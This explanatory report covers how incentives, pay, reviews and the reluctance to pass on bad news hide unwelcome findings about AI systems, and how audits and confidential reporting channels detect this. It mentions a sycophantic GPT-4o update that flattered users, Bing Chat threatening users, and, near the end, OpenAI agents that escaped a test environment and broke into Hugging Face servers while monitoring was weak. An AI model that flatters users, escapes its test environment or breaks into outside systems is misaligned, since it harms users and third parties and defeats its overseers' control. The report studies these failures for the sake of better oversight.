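# How incentives and selective reporting hide unwelcome findings about AI systems, and how audits detect it

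## How a finding becomes a lesson, and where it can be lost

Companies that build or use AI systems learn how those systems behave by testing them, observing their use, asking experienced staff and doing research. Few of the people who rely on that knowledge see the raw material. A chief executive reads a summary, a regulator or customer reads what the company publishes, and a new engineer inherits a testing procedure without being told about the events that led to it. In each case, a person's choice or a set procedure has determined what gets passed on. If bad news is left out more often than good news, these people can form a false picture even when every statement they read is true. An audit checks for this loss by comparing what an organisation reported with the evidence it had.

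A *finding* is anything an organisation observes about an AI system: a test result, an incident, a staff member's judgement or a research result. A finding is *unwelcome* if it counts against a conclusion that the organisation, or someone in it, would prefer. People can differ on whether the same finding is welcome. A failed safety test is unwelcome to the team about to launch the model, but welcome to the researcher whose paper predicted the failure.

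A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by seeing an unfair sample of the evidence that exists. The *selection rule* determines which findings people keep, count or report, and it may be unwritten. *Hidden selection* is selection whose rule or extent is unknown to the people who rely on the result because they have not been told. *Selective reporting* is the narrower practice of reporting some results and leaving out others because of what they show.

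This report also uses four terms from AI development. A *run* is one attempt by an AI system at a test or task. A *variant* is one of several versions of a model that a developer makes and tests before choosing one for release. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. A *risk report* is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. A developer may put many variants through many runs, so every such document leaves out most of the raw results. Leaving results out is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when the choice of results depends on what they show and the reader cannot tell.

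### One finding at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and began a full rollback the following Monday. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company knew before the launch, in enough detail to trace a single finding from the start.

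The first loss occurred because no evaluation in OpenAI's launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI ran automated tests on the candidate model, had in-house experts spend time talking to it, ran safety evaluations, and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions fare in real use. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI was researching neighbouring problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process. The most direct evidence therefore never existed, and an auditor who read every file in the company would not have found it. Gaps like this arise partly because some things are easier to test than others. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of social bias, where developers can fairly easily train a language model out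 of openly harmful statements about a group, while subtler biases in its associations persist.

People can notice problems that no test measures, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did. They said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the testers reported their unease without naming the problem.

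Many observations never reach anyone but the person who made them. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations learn from experience, reports that a good deal of experience goes unrecorded because recording it takes too much effort. Organisations also treat some outcomes as relevant to the future and others as not. A firm may never compare an investment's projected return with its actual return, or it may decide that an awkward exception sets no precedent. A team that dismisses an odd test result as a glitch is doing much the same.

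Legal risk gives companies another reason not to put findings in writing. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email their supervisors about a design's dangers, since the emails may later help to sway a jury. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 American case, as a precedent for companies losing in court after their staff had discussed risks in writing. They argue that companies will therefore tend to suppress documentation of dangers unless rules require them to keep it. The advice and the precedent establish an incentive, but both come from outside the AI industry, and neither is evidence of how often AI companies act on it. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans to collect and keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework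 for managing catastrophic risks.

Even a written finding usually has to pass through people who summarise it before it reaches senior managers. Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes managers at all levels who "rounded out" sentences in their reports, partly to avoid upsetting those at the top and partly to cover themselves. Lower-level managers knew about an error, and could have predicted its consequences, several years before it cost millions of dollars and closed major facilities. The account is only a few lines long and names no firm, so it is limited evidence.

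Argyris's seminar exercise is better evidence for the habit behind it. He gave 15 top officers of a large corporation some sentences in which an executive, Y, tells an older colleague that his work has slipped. The officers wrote that Y was blunt and insensitive. Argyris pointed out that telling Y so would also be blunt and insensitive, and they answered that they would never say it to him. "We're too smart to say what we think," one added. When they scripted the conversation they would have with Y, ten of the 15 opened with leading questions that concealed their judgment. Argyris reports the same results from 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people. These were imagined conversations with a peer, and passing a test result up to a vice-president is a different case. Still, the officers held back even when they risked only awkwardness, not pay or promotion.

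A better reporting system may not help much. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, argues that senior managers have to work from abstract figures because nobody could absorb all the local detail. Staff who feel unjustly judged by those figures, he argues, may withhold information or doctor their reports. Management then tightens its controls, which makes staff more fearful and protective. Argyris watched the top managers of a large newspaper install a new financial information system to cure infighting. A year later, certain errors had gone, but the more difficult ones were hidden inside the new system.

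At OpenAI, the testers' unease reached the people deciding whether to launch, but they overruled it. As OpenAI describes it, they had to choose whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and a good A/B test because of a few subjective flags. OpenAI launched the update and now calls that "the wrong call". Its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, so a flattering model could be expected to do well on them. The decision-makers gave the testers' concerns too little weight against a measure that was probably biased in the update's favour.

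The last step was publication. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not proactively announce the update, and its release notes gave too little information about what had changed. It describes its safety testing in public system cards for "big new launches", and this update was not one. The testers' doubts became public on 2 May, a week after the rollout, in an account that OpenAI wrote because the launch had visibly gone wrong. If the testers' unease had concerned a harm that nobody noticed, OpenAI would probably not have published an account. A single case like this can show where a finding may disappear, but not how often that happens.

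Documents that developers do publish have a similar weakness. *Model cards*, the short descriptions that accompany a model, come from developers who want the model to look good. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a general problem with relying on information from an interested party. It proposes making the card, the usage policy and the licence agree with one another, so that a gap in one should be harder to maintain. That might expose inconsistencies, but it would not reveal a finding omitted from all three.

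### Lessons without the history

Levitt and March describe organisations as learning by turning inferences about the past into *routines*, which they define broadly to include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history". A newcomer can follow a routine without having lived through the event behind it, but cannot check whether the lesson was the right one to draw. If the people who lived through the event leave without passing on what it implied, that knowledge can be lost too. In practice, then, an organisation learns only from events that left a record.

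OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update was a change of routine in this sense. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as grounds to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. Argyris calls correcting an error within existing instructions *single-loop learning*, as when a thermostat turns the heat on at 68 degrees. *Double-loop learning* would mean asking whether 68 is the right setting. Withdrawing the update was single-loop, while letting human judgement overrule good metrics would be double-loop because it changes what counts as passing. Argyris holds that most organisations suppress double-loop inquiry, often without realising it, because it threatens policies and the people who support them. OpenAI made its promises within a week of the rollback, and the promises alone don't show that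 it kept them.

Even a complete record needs interpreting. In the research that Levitt and March review, leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on others or on outside forces, and advocates of a policy tend to conclude from its failure that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. People can therefore pass on an unwelcome finding intact at every stage and still use it to argue for continuing the same approach.

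### A hundred findings, two filters

These steps can have a large combined effect even if none of them blocks every unwelcome finding. Suppose a company produces 100 findings about a model, 70 welcome and 30 unwelcome. A team lead summarizes them, and a manager then briefs the executives. Each passes on a welcome finding with probability 0.9 and an unwelcome one with probability 0.3. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a finding's chances at the second step do not depend on what happened at the first.

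| | Welcome | Unwelcome | Unwelcome share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| After one step | 63 | 9 | 12.5% |
| After two steps | 56.7 | 2.7 | 4.5% |

On average, the executives hear of about 57 welcome findings and 3 unwelcome ones. The unwelcome share has fallen from 30% to under 5% without anyone lying. Each step cuts the ratio of unwelcome to welcome findings by two-thirds, so another step with the same rates would lower the unwelcome share to about 1.6%.

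The share of unwelcome findings falls because the two rates differ. If each step dropped half of all findings, about 18 welcome and 7 or 8 unwelcome ones would arrive, and the unwelcome share would still be 30%. For safety, the chance of losing a particular finding matters more than the averages, because one severe finding may outweigh dozens of mild ones. Each unwelcome finding has a 9% chance of getting through both steps, and in about 6% of cases none of the 30 would.

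The executives in this example would see almost nothing but success. When an organisation succeeds whatever it does, it reinforces the routines it happens to be using, and its people feel strongly that they are learning. Levitt and March call this *superstitious learning*. A filtered record could plausibly have the same effect even if the organisation were not succeeding.

### Suppression, accident and stated reasons

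Most of these losses look the same to readers, who do not know that a result is missing. But the causes and remedies differ a good deal.

*Deliberate suppression*, in which someone knows of a finding and withholds it because of what it shows, is hard to establish from outside. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems and, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. They attribute this to public relations, which is a reasonable guess, but they offer no internal evidence for it. Microsoft may also have published nothing because its engineers never worked out the causes.

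Selection can also happen without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for presenting AI test results in a common format, draws on a growing community repository. The repository lacks results that nobody contributed or collected automatically, and these probably differ systematically from the results it has, in ways the scheme does not model. Inside organisations, the usual source of unintended selection is what Argyris calls *defensive routines*, habits that protect people from threat or embarrassment and also keep the organisation from learning. Argyris (1995), in *Action science and organizational learning*, holds that people create them unintentionally. The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* gives an example. Employees told a chief executive that whenever they got no pay rise, their managers blamed the budget. He replied that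 there was no budget for pay rises. The managers had inferred an unspoken one and were using it as an excuse, and he may well not have known this.

In *withholding for a stated reason*, a company keeps back details to protect security, someone's privacy or a trade secret, and says that it is doing so. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions, for instance to protect its training methods and the organisations it works with. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly why, but they may not know how much. A company can also use a legitimate reason to hide an unwelcome finding. Security is a good reason to cut the instructions for an attack, but a company could also cite it to cut the fact that the attack worked. A useful check is whether the same reason would have removed a welcome finding of the same kind. Somebody has to see the original to answer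 that, which is why Casper and colleagues propose giving the public redacted documents and the authorities unredacted ones. Anthropic says it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

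Motive matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix, but it doesn't change the size of the reader's mistake. The rates of 0.9 and 0.3 could result from a manager burying bad results, tired engineers writing up whatever is easiest to explain, or a security officer removing details of successful attacks. In each case, 57 welcome findings and 3 unwelcome ones reach the reader. A reader who knew both rates could estimate from those numbers that there were originally roughly 70 welcome findings and 30 unwelcome ones. Without the rates, a reader would naturally conclude that about one finding in twenty was unwelcome.

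## How performance review and pay change what staff report

The rates of 0.9 and 0.3 in that calculation represent many people's decisions about whether to mention something they have noticed. An engineer who reports a failed test may have to write it up, delay a colleague's launch and explain why she did not catch the problem sooner. If her report prevents harm, most of the benefit goes to users and to colleagues who may never hear of it. A *performance review*, the periodic assessment that decides an employee's pay, promotion and continued employment, can add to these drawbacks for her or offset them.

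### The reporting inequality

In a simple model, an employee reports a finding when

**c + sV + dH > e + pL**

The left side is the sum of her reasons to report, and the right side is the sum of her reasons to keep quiet. The figures in this example are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Credit that the review gives for reporting | $0 |
| V | Value of the report to everyone else | $100,000 |
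| s | Share of that value she counts as her own, from conscience or a stake in the company | 1% |
| d | Chance that someone later discovers she kept quiet | 5% |
| H | Penalty for having kept quiet | $5,000 |
| e | Cost to her of the time and delay | $500 |
| p | Chance that the report brings her blame | 20% |
| L | What the blame would cost her in pay and prospects | $10,000 |

Reporting the finding is worth $1,250 to the employee, and keeping quiet is worth $2,500. She would be $1,250 worse off if she reported it, so she says nothing, and the company loses a finding worth $100,000.

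A review system sets c, H and L fairly directly, and it influences d and p. Any one of several changes would be enough here. Cutting the chance of blame to 5% lowers the right side to $1,000. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% increases the left side to $3,500, and a $1,500 credit for reporting increases it to $2,750. The review has less influence over s. Owning company shares might raise s for a finding that saves the company money, but might lower it for one that mainly protects outsiders and delays a launch.

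Reviews can also do damage by rewarding low counts of reported incidents. Suppose Team A has 20 incidents in a year and reports 16 (80%), while Team B has 30 and reports 9 (30%). Under such a review, Team B's manager is promoted, even though that team had 50% more incidents and left 21 of them unreported.

Team A's manager can bring the team's count below Team B's in two ways. One is to cut incidents from 20 to 11 while keeping the present reporting rate. The other, which is much easier, is to keep all 20 incidents and let the reporting rate fall below 45%. The manager doesn't have to order anyone to report less, since sighing when somebody brings up another incident may be enough. If Team A's rate falls to 30%, like Team B's, the company's total drops from 25 reports to 15, and the executives see what looks like a 40% improvement in a year when the number of incidents stayed at 50.

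### Rewarding what the company can measure

Incident counts are one case of a wider problem in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The critics thought a fixed wage would be better.

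In the model, a worker divides her effort among tasks, and her strain depends only on the total. Her employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured output. She spends each extra hour on the task that earns her more, so she will divide her time between two tasks only if an extra hour on either earns the same. An extra hour on a task that nobody can measure earns her nothing, so she will do both a measured and an unmeasured task only if the rate on the measured one is zero.

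Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so an employee on a fixed wage still works. Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week and will divide them as her manager asks. On a fixed salary, she spends 30 hours building features and 10 investigating odd test results. Then her manager introduces a bonus for each feature. Each hour of investigation now means a smaller bonus, so in the model she stops investigating entirely and perhaps works 45 hours on features. If features are worthless without some investigation, the company pays her more and gets nothing of value. For a case of this kind, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract within their model has no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

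That all-or-nothing result depends on an hour of one task being exactly as tiring as an hour of the other. In a more general version, the best rate for the measured task is a fraction whose top line is

**B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)**

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit she adds to the measured one. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and she takes half a unit from the unmeasured task for each unit she adds, the numerator is 6 instead of 10. If B₂ is 30, the numerator is −5, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. The denominator shrinks the reward further when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and a stronger reward for the measured task makes sense.

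Looking for unknown problems is an extreme case of unmeasured work. A company can count the problems that staff report, but not the ones they would have found with another day of looking. One remedy that follows from the theory is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For example, a company could pay its product engineers bonuses and its testers a plain salary.

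Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Neither pattern is direct evidence of whether staff hide bad news. A footnote describes a more relevant case, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her performance rating. She corrupted the measure itself, which is worse than neglecting work it didn't cover. A fixed salary offers less protection than the model implies if an annual review of the same measured output decides who gets promoted.

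### Agreeing with the boss

Many companies ask a manager to judge each person's work instead of relying on crude counts. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives staff a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The pressure comes from the firm's need to get people to work, so it can arise even when the supervisor isn't vain.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate and wants to reward her for effort. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the true number, he can only compare her estimate with his own, so he has to reward her for coming close to his.

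Suppose an analyst estimates how often a safeguard fails, and she is rewarded for reporting a figure close to what her manager believes. He thinks the rate is 4%, and her tests point to 12%. If she has no idea of his view, 12% is also her best guess at what he thinks, because both are trying to estimate the same thing. She does best by reporting it, and careful testing helps her because it brings her estimate closer to his on average. If she gets a hint of his view, she can do better by moving her answer towards it, say to 6%. He takes her figure as independent support for his own and grows more confident, although much of her answer came from his opinion.

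Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to forgo incentive contracts, because weaker incentives preserve honesty. Employees' desire to conform also makes firms more likely to centralise decisions. Both results depend on how soon the manager can check an employee's opinion against what actually happens. An employee who forecasts next month's score on a test has good reason to give her real opinion, because her manager will soon be able to judge her by the actual score. But an estimate of how often a model might cause a rare, severe harm may go unchecked for years. In the example of the safeguard, the manager could also avoid the problem by having someone repeat the tests without knowing either figure.

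### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Neither of these theories assumes that people dislike delivering bad news. Psychologists call the tendency to pass on good news and hold back bad the *mum effect*, and one of the first tests of it was a laboratory experiment by Rosen and Tesser (1970). As Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984) describe it in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, while each of 36 subjects worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant should call home for some news, which was either good or bad. The experimenters then left, and the other participant, an actor, walked in.

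Of the 36 subjects, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also said it was good, but when it was bad, 26% said so, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. These rates are fairly close to the invented 0.9 and 0.3 in the earlier example, though a stranger's phone call is very different from a briefing to executives. The subjects had nothing to gain by keeping quiet and faced no performance review.

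In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied whether the person who returned to the room was the one the news concerned or a neutral third party. When it was the third party, 85% of subjects mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. When it was the person concerned, all subjects passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the same holds in companies, an engineer should find it easier to tell a safety team about a flaw than to tell the manager whose launch it threatens.

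People may withhold bad news to protect themselves or to spare the person receiving it. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then got in touch to ask about it. Among the 309 students left after excluding those who misremembered how the friend had made contact, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and fear of looking bad did not predict it reliably. The students were not at fault for the imagined failure, so these motives may matter to different degrees for someone reporting a flaw in her own work. If staff hold back partly out of kindness, a promise not to punish them for reporting bad news will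 remove only some of their reluctance.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a field experiment in which people had no personal relationship with the recipient. Researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders were more likely to send on cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The reluctance to pass on bad news seems to exist outside the laboratory, but to depend a good deal on circumstances.

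An explicit duty to report may make people less reluctant to deliver bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 undergraduates play middle managers instructed to relay budget decisions to the supervisors below them. The researchers expected the students to distance themselves from bad news by sending a memo, but the students more often delivered it face to face. The comparison with Rosen and Tesser is loose because so much else differed, but a company that makes reporting part of someone's job at least removes the easiest option, which is to treat the news as none of their business.

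### When a whole organisation keeps quiet

In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) focus on an organisation's climate rather than on individual employees. They argue that managers tend to centralise decisions and neglect channels for staff feedback if they fear negative feedback and believe that staff are self-interested and that management knows best. In their account, staff discuss their experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how silence could spread but does not measure how often it does.

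Staff act on the risk they believe in, so one colleague's bad experience can raise everyone's estimate of p in the inequality. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* quotes an interviewee who had escalated problems on a software project as far as possible. Management took the interviewee out to lunch, thanked them and ended their employment. The belief that reporting is pointless lowers V, because a report that nobody acts on is worth nothing to anyone. In several failed projects the article describes, participants warned powerful decision-makers before the collapse, without success. OpenAI's expert testers had a milder version of this experience when the company launched the sycophantic update despite their unease.

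### Evidence from hospitals, safety bonuses and software projects

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a team studying drug errors in hospitals. In results published in 1996, she reported that well-led nursing teams with good working relationships had higher detected error rates, although she had expected them to make fewer errors. The pattern grew slightly stronger when she adjusted for how ill the patients were.

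Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to report mistakes. According to Harvard Magazine, the eight units in her analysis ranged from authoritarian and punitive to open and supportive. A nurse in a punitive unit said she had been made to feel like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. Managers of the more open units talked to their staff about their own mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor Edmondson's survey, interviewed and observed the nurses. They differed in how willing they were to talk about errors, and the differences supported Edmondson's explanation.

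Investigators had detected the errors partly by asking staff, and partly by reading patients' records, so a unit whose staff spoke openly would look worse than one whose staff were afraid to, even if both had made the same number of mistakes. The study covered only eight units and had no independent count of every error, so it does not establish that the open units were safer. They could have made more mistakes as well as admitting to more. But the study does give a good reason not to rank units by their detected errors, and the review of Teams A and B ranked the teams this way.

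Safety bonuses in factories and on building sites raise the same difficulty. A bonus for a month without a recorded injury rewards workers for avoiding injuries, but also for hiding them. If the whole crew shares the bonus, a worker who reports an injury loses money and risks the anger of colleagues. A fall in recorded injuries could therefore mean fewer injuries or less reporting. Separating injuries by severity can help distinguish the two, because a broken leg is much harder to conceal than a sprain. If minor injuries fall sharply after the bonus begins and severe ones stay level, under-reporting is a plausible explanation, although a campaign that prevented only minor injuries would produce the same pattern.

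Research on software projects looks more directly at reports that staff write for their superiors. The best-known figure comes from Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007). According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the study reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers and found that they wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. At those rates, more than 40 in every 100 reports would be too optimistic and fewer than 20 too pessimistic.

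The 60% figure is better read as an estimate from a model than as a count of reports checked against the facts. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) says the same research grew out of a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and on the sample of 56 managers. It also limits the 60% to high-risk projects and says the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown. Mark Keil worked on the original study, so his more cautious description deserves weight.

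In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who had higher career aspirations or were more willing to take risks were more likely to misreport, as were those in workplaces that tolerated self-interest. In another survey, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, the power of the executive in charge over a project manager's future career was a strong predictor of optimistic reports. One interviewee said that telling an executive to drop his favourite project would be "career suicide, to be honest". This career risk is the term L in the inequality, and the surveys suggest that it matters. They rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, though, and people who misreport at work may also do so in a questionnaire.

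The evidence on whether closer checking reduces biased reporting is mixed. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems, found more bias in projects that were large, important and short of controls, which suggests that more control would help. But Keil and colleagues found that scrutiny could also make reporting more defensive. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people about nine projects in one American state, where an oversight board audited the work and could cut off its funding. On some projects, teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and responded with defensive reporting. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams even more defensive.

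Both findings could be correct. An audit raises d, the chance of discovering that someone kept quiet. If staff expect the auditor to treat every admitted problem as a failing, the audit also raises pL, which can outweigh the increase in d. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that project managers also report to a separate office whose head acts as their mentor, which should make honest answers less risky. The 1972 experiment, where people spoke more freely to someone the news did not concern, is consistent with this advice.

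### Reviews that count AI use

These pressures also affect what companies learn about their own use of AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. A company can easily count how often someone opens an AI tool, but it is much harder to measure whether the work got better. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding the count would produce more use, including use that helps nobody.

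A manager could instead ask staff how much time the tools save them. If staff know the manager is enthusiastic about AI, this runs into Prendergast's problem. They have a reason to say what the manager wants to hear, and little risk of being contradicted, because hardly anyone will find out how long the task would have taken without AI. An engineer who spent two days repairing AI-written code has a reason to leave out this unwelcome finding, because reporting it could hurt her performance review.

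These are predictions from theory. Shopify's memo shows that the incentive exists, but it isn't evidence that anyone there exaggerated. A fair test would compare the savings that staff report with savings measured by timing the work, in one group whose reviews count AI use and another whose reviews do not. If the first group reported five hours saved for every two measured, and the second group reported three for every two, the reviews would be a likely cause of the difference. Without such a comparison, a company that starts to reward AI use can't assume that a rise in reported savings means staff are saving more time.

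### Paying for reports or protecting the people who make them

Paying staff a credit c to report more also rewards worthless reports. With a credit of $1,500 and $500 worth of effort, an employee gains $1,000 by writing up a trivial glitch, which carries no risk of blame. Reducing the chance of blame instead makes a serious report worth filing without encouraging trivial ones, which would still take $500 worth of her time and earn her nothing.

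Rewarding staff for reporting problems can bring in so many trivial reports that they hide the serious ones. Suppose staff know of 40 serious problems and report 15, and the safety team examines all 15. With a reward, staff report all 40 and 400 trivial problems as well. If the team has time to examine only 100 reports and can't tell in advance which matter, it will examine about nine serious ones, fewer than before. The company could pay only for reports that prove valuable, but someone would have to judge their value, and staff would learn to report the problems that person already worries about.

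The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, works mainly by reducing blame. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential accounts of unsafe events. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, but NASA removes the reporter's name and other identifying details before sharing a report. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes.

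The FAA also generally waives the penalty for a violation it learns of from another source if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person meets certain other conditions, such as having a clean recent record. A pilot therefore has a strong reason to file if she suspects that a controller noticed her mistake, but less reason if she is sure that nobody saw it, so the reports are probably not a representative sample of mistakes.

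The number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows what fraction of events people report, several people may report the same event, and NASA does not verify every account. Suppose 100 runway errors occur in one year and people report 20% of them, then 80 occur the next year and people report 40%. The number of reports rises from 20 to 32, a 60% increase, while the number of errors falls by 20%. Individual reports are more useful than the count, since a single clear account of a confusing runway sign is enough reason to send someone to look at the sign.

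The scheme protects pilots only from action by the FAA. An airline that hears about the event another way can still discipline the pilot. A company that sets up its own confidential channel has a harder task, because it both receives the reports and writes the performance reviews.

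## What AI company staff risk when they report a problem

An AI company controls its employees' performance reviews, jobs, shares and access to its systems, so staff who report a problem may put any of these at risk. Shares can be the largest of these stakes at a fast-growing AI developer. Companies usually hand them over in instalments, a process called *vesting*, and an employee who leaves early normally loses any that have not vested.

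The engineer in the reporting inequality example kept quiet because speaking up would have cost her $2,500 in time and expected blame. Suppose, again using invented figures, that she also holds $1.2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 2% chance that reporting will get her fired. That adds $24,000 to her expected cost of reporting. She would previously have reported a problem if doing so was worth more than $225,000 to everyone else, but that threshold is now about $2.6 million.

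Confidentiality agreements extend the risk past an employee's last day, because the company can sue her if she discloses its secrets after she leaves. A *non-disparagement agreement* bars her from criticising the company even if what she says is true and reveals no secret. Losing access to projects or data is harder for outsiders to notice. If a manager moves a researcher off a project or closes a database to her, she can't easily prove that this was punishment, but she will have less to report in future.

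### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and its paperwork let it cancel the vested shares of people who refused. Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned, so OpenAI could pressure even people who had nothing more to gain from it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so people who read a former employee's friendly remarks about OpenAI could not tell that criticism could have cost that person a large sum.

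Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he wanted to be able to criticise the company.

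OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after the press exposed the terms. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the agreement bound both sides. It also told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It may well never have cancelled any, but the threat could still have done harm, because people who signed gave the company no reason to carry it out.

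The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

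Some companies have since put promises in writing. OpenAI published a policy for raising concerns in 2024. The same year, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises cover what staff may say and where. They can't make managers act on a concern, and the company can still dismiss the person who raised it and give a different reason.

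### The warnings about monitoring

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, which DT Next republished, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra safeguards followed, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months but the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

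Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, answered that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the exchange of emails in his published remarks.

The reporters saw the messages, so their account is stronger than one based on memory. But the employees are anonymous and the full exchange is not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the employees asked for or what else the executives considered. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

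Later evidence suggests the two employees were worried about the right thing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 29 October that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack and its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates what better monitoring would have caught in July.

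As with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, people who could act on the concern heard it but decided that the case for launching was stronger. Later, on 31 August, OpenAI replied to questions about its security from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar and 19 other House Democrats have since written that the reply didn't mention the employees' warnings.

People outside OpenAI also had trouble when they reported problems. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. Hacktron risked less by annoying him than an employee would, since an employee who got the same reply would have to wonder what it meant for her next review.

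### Three dismissals

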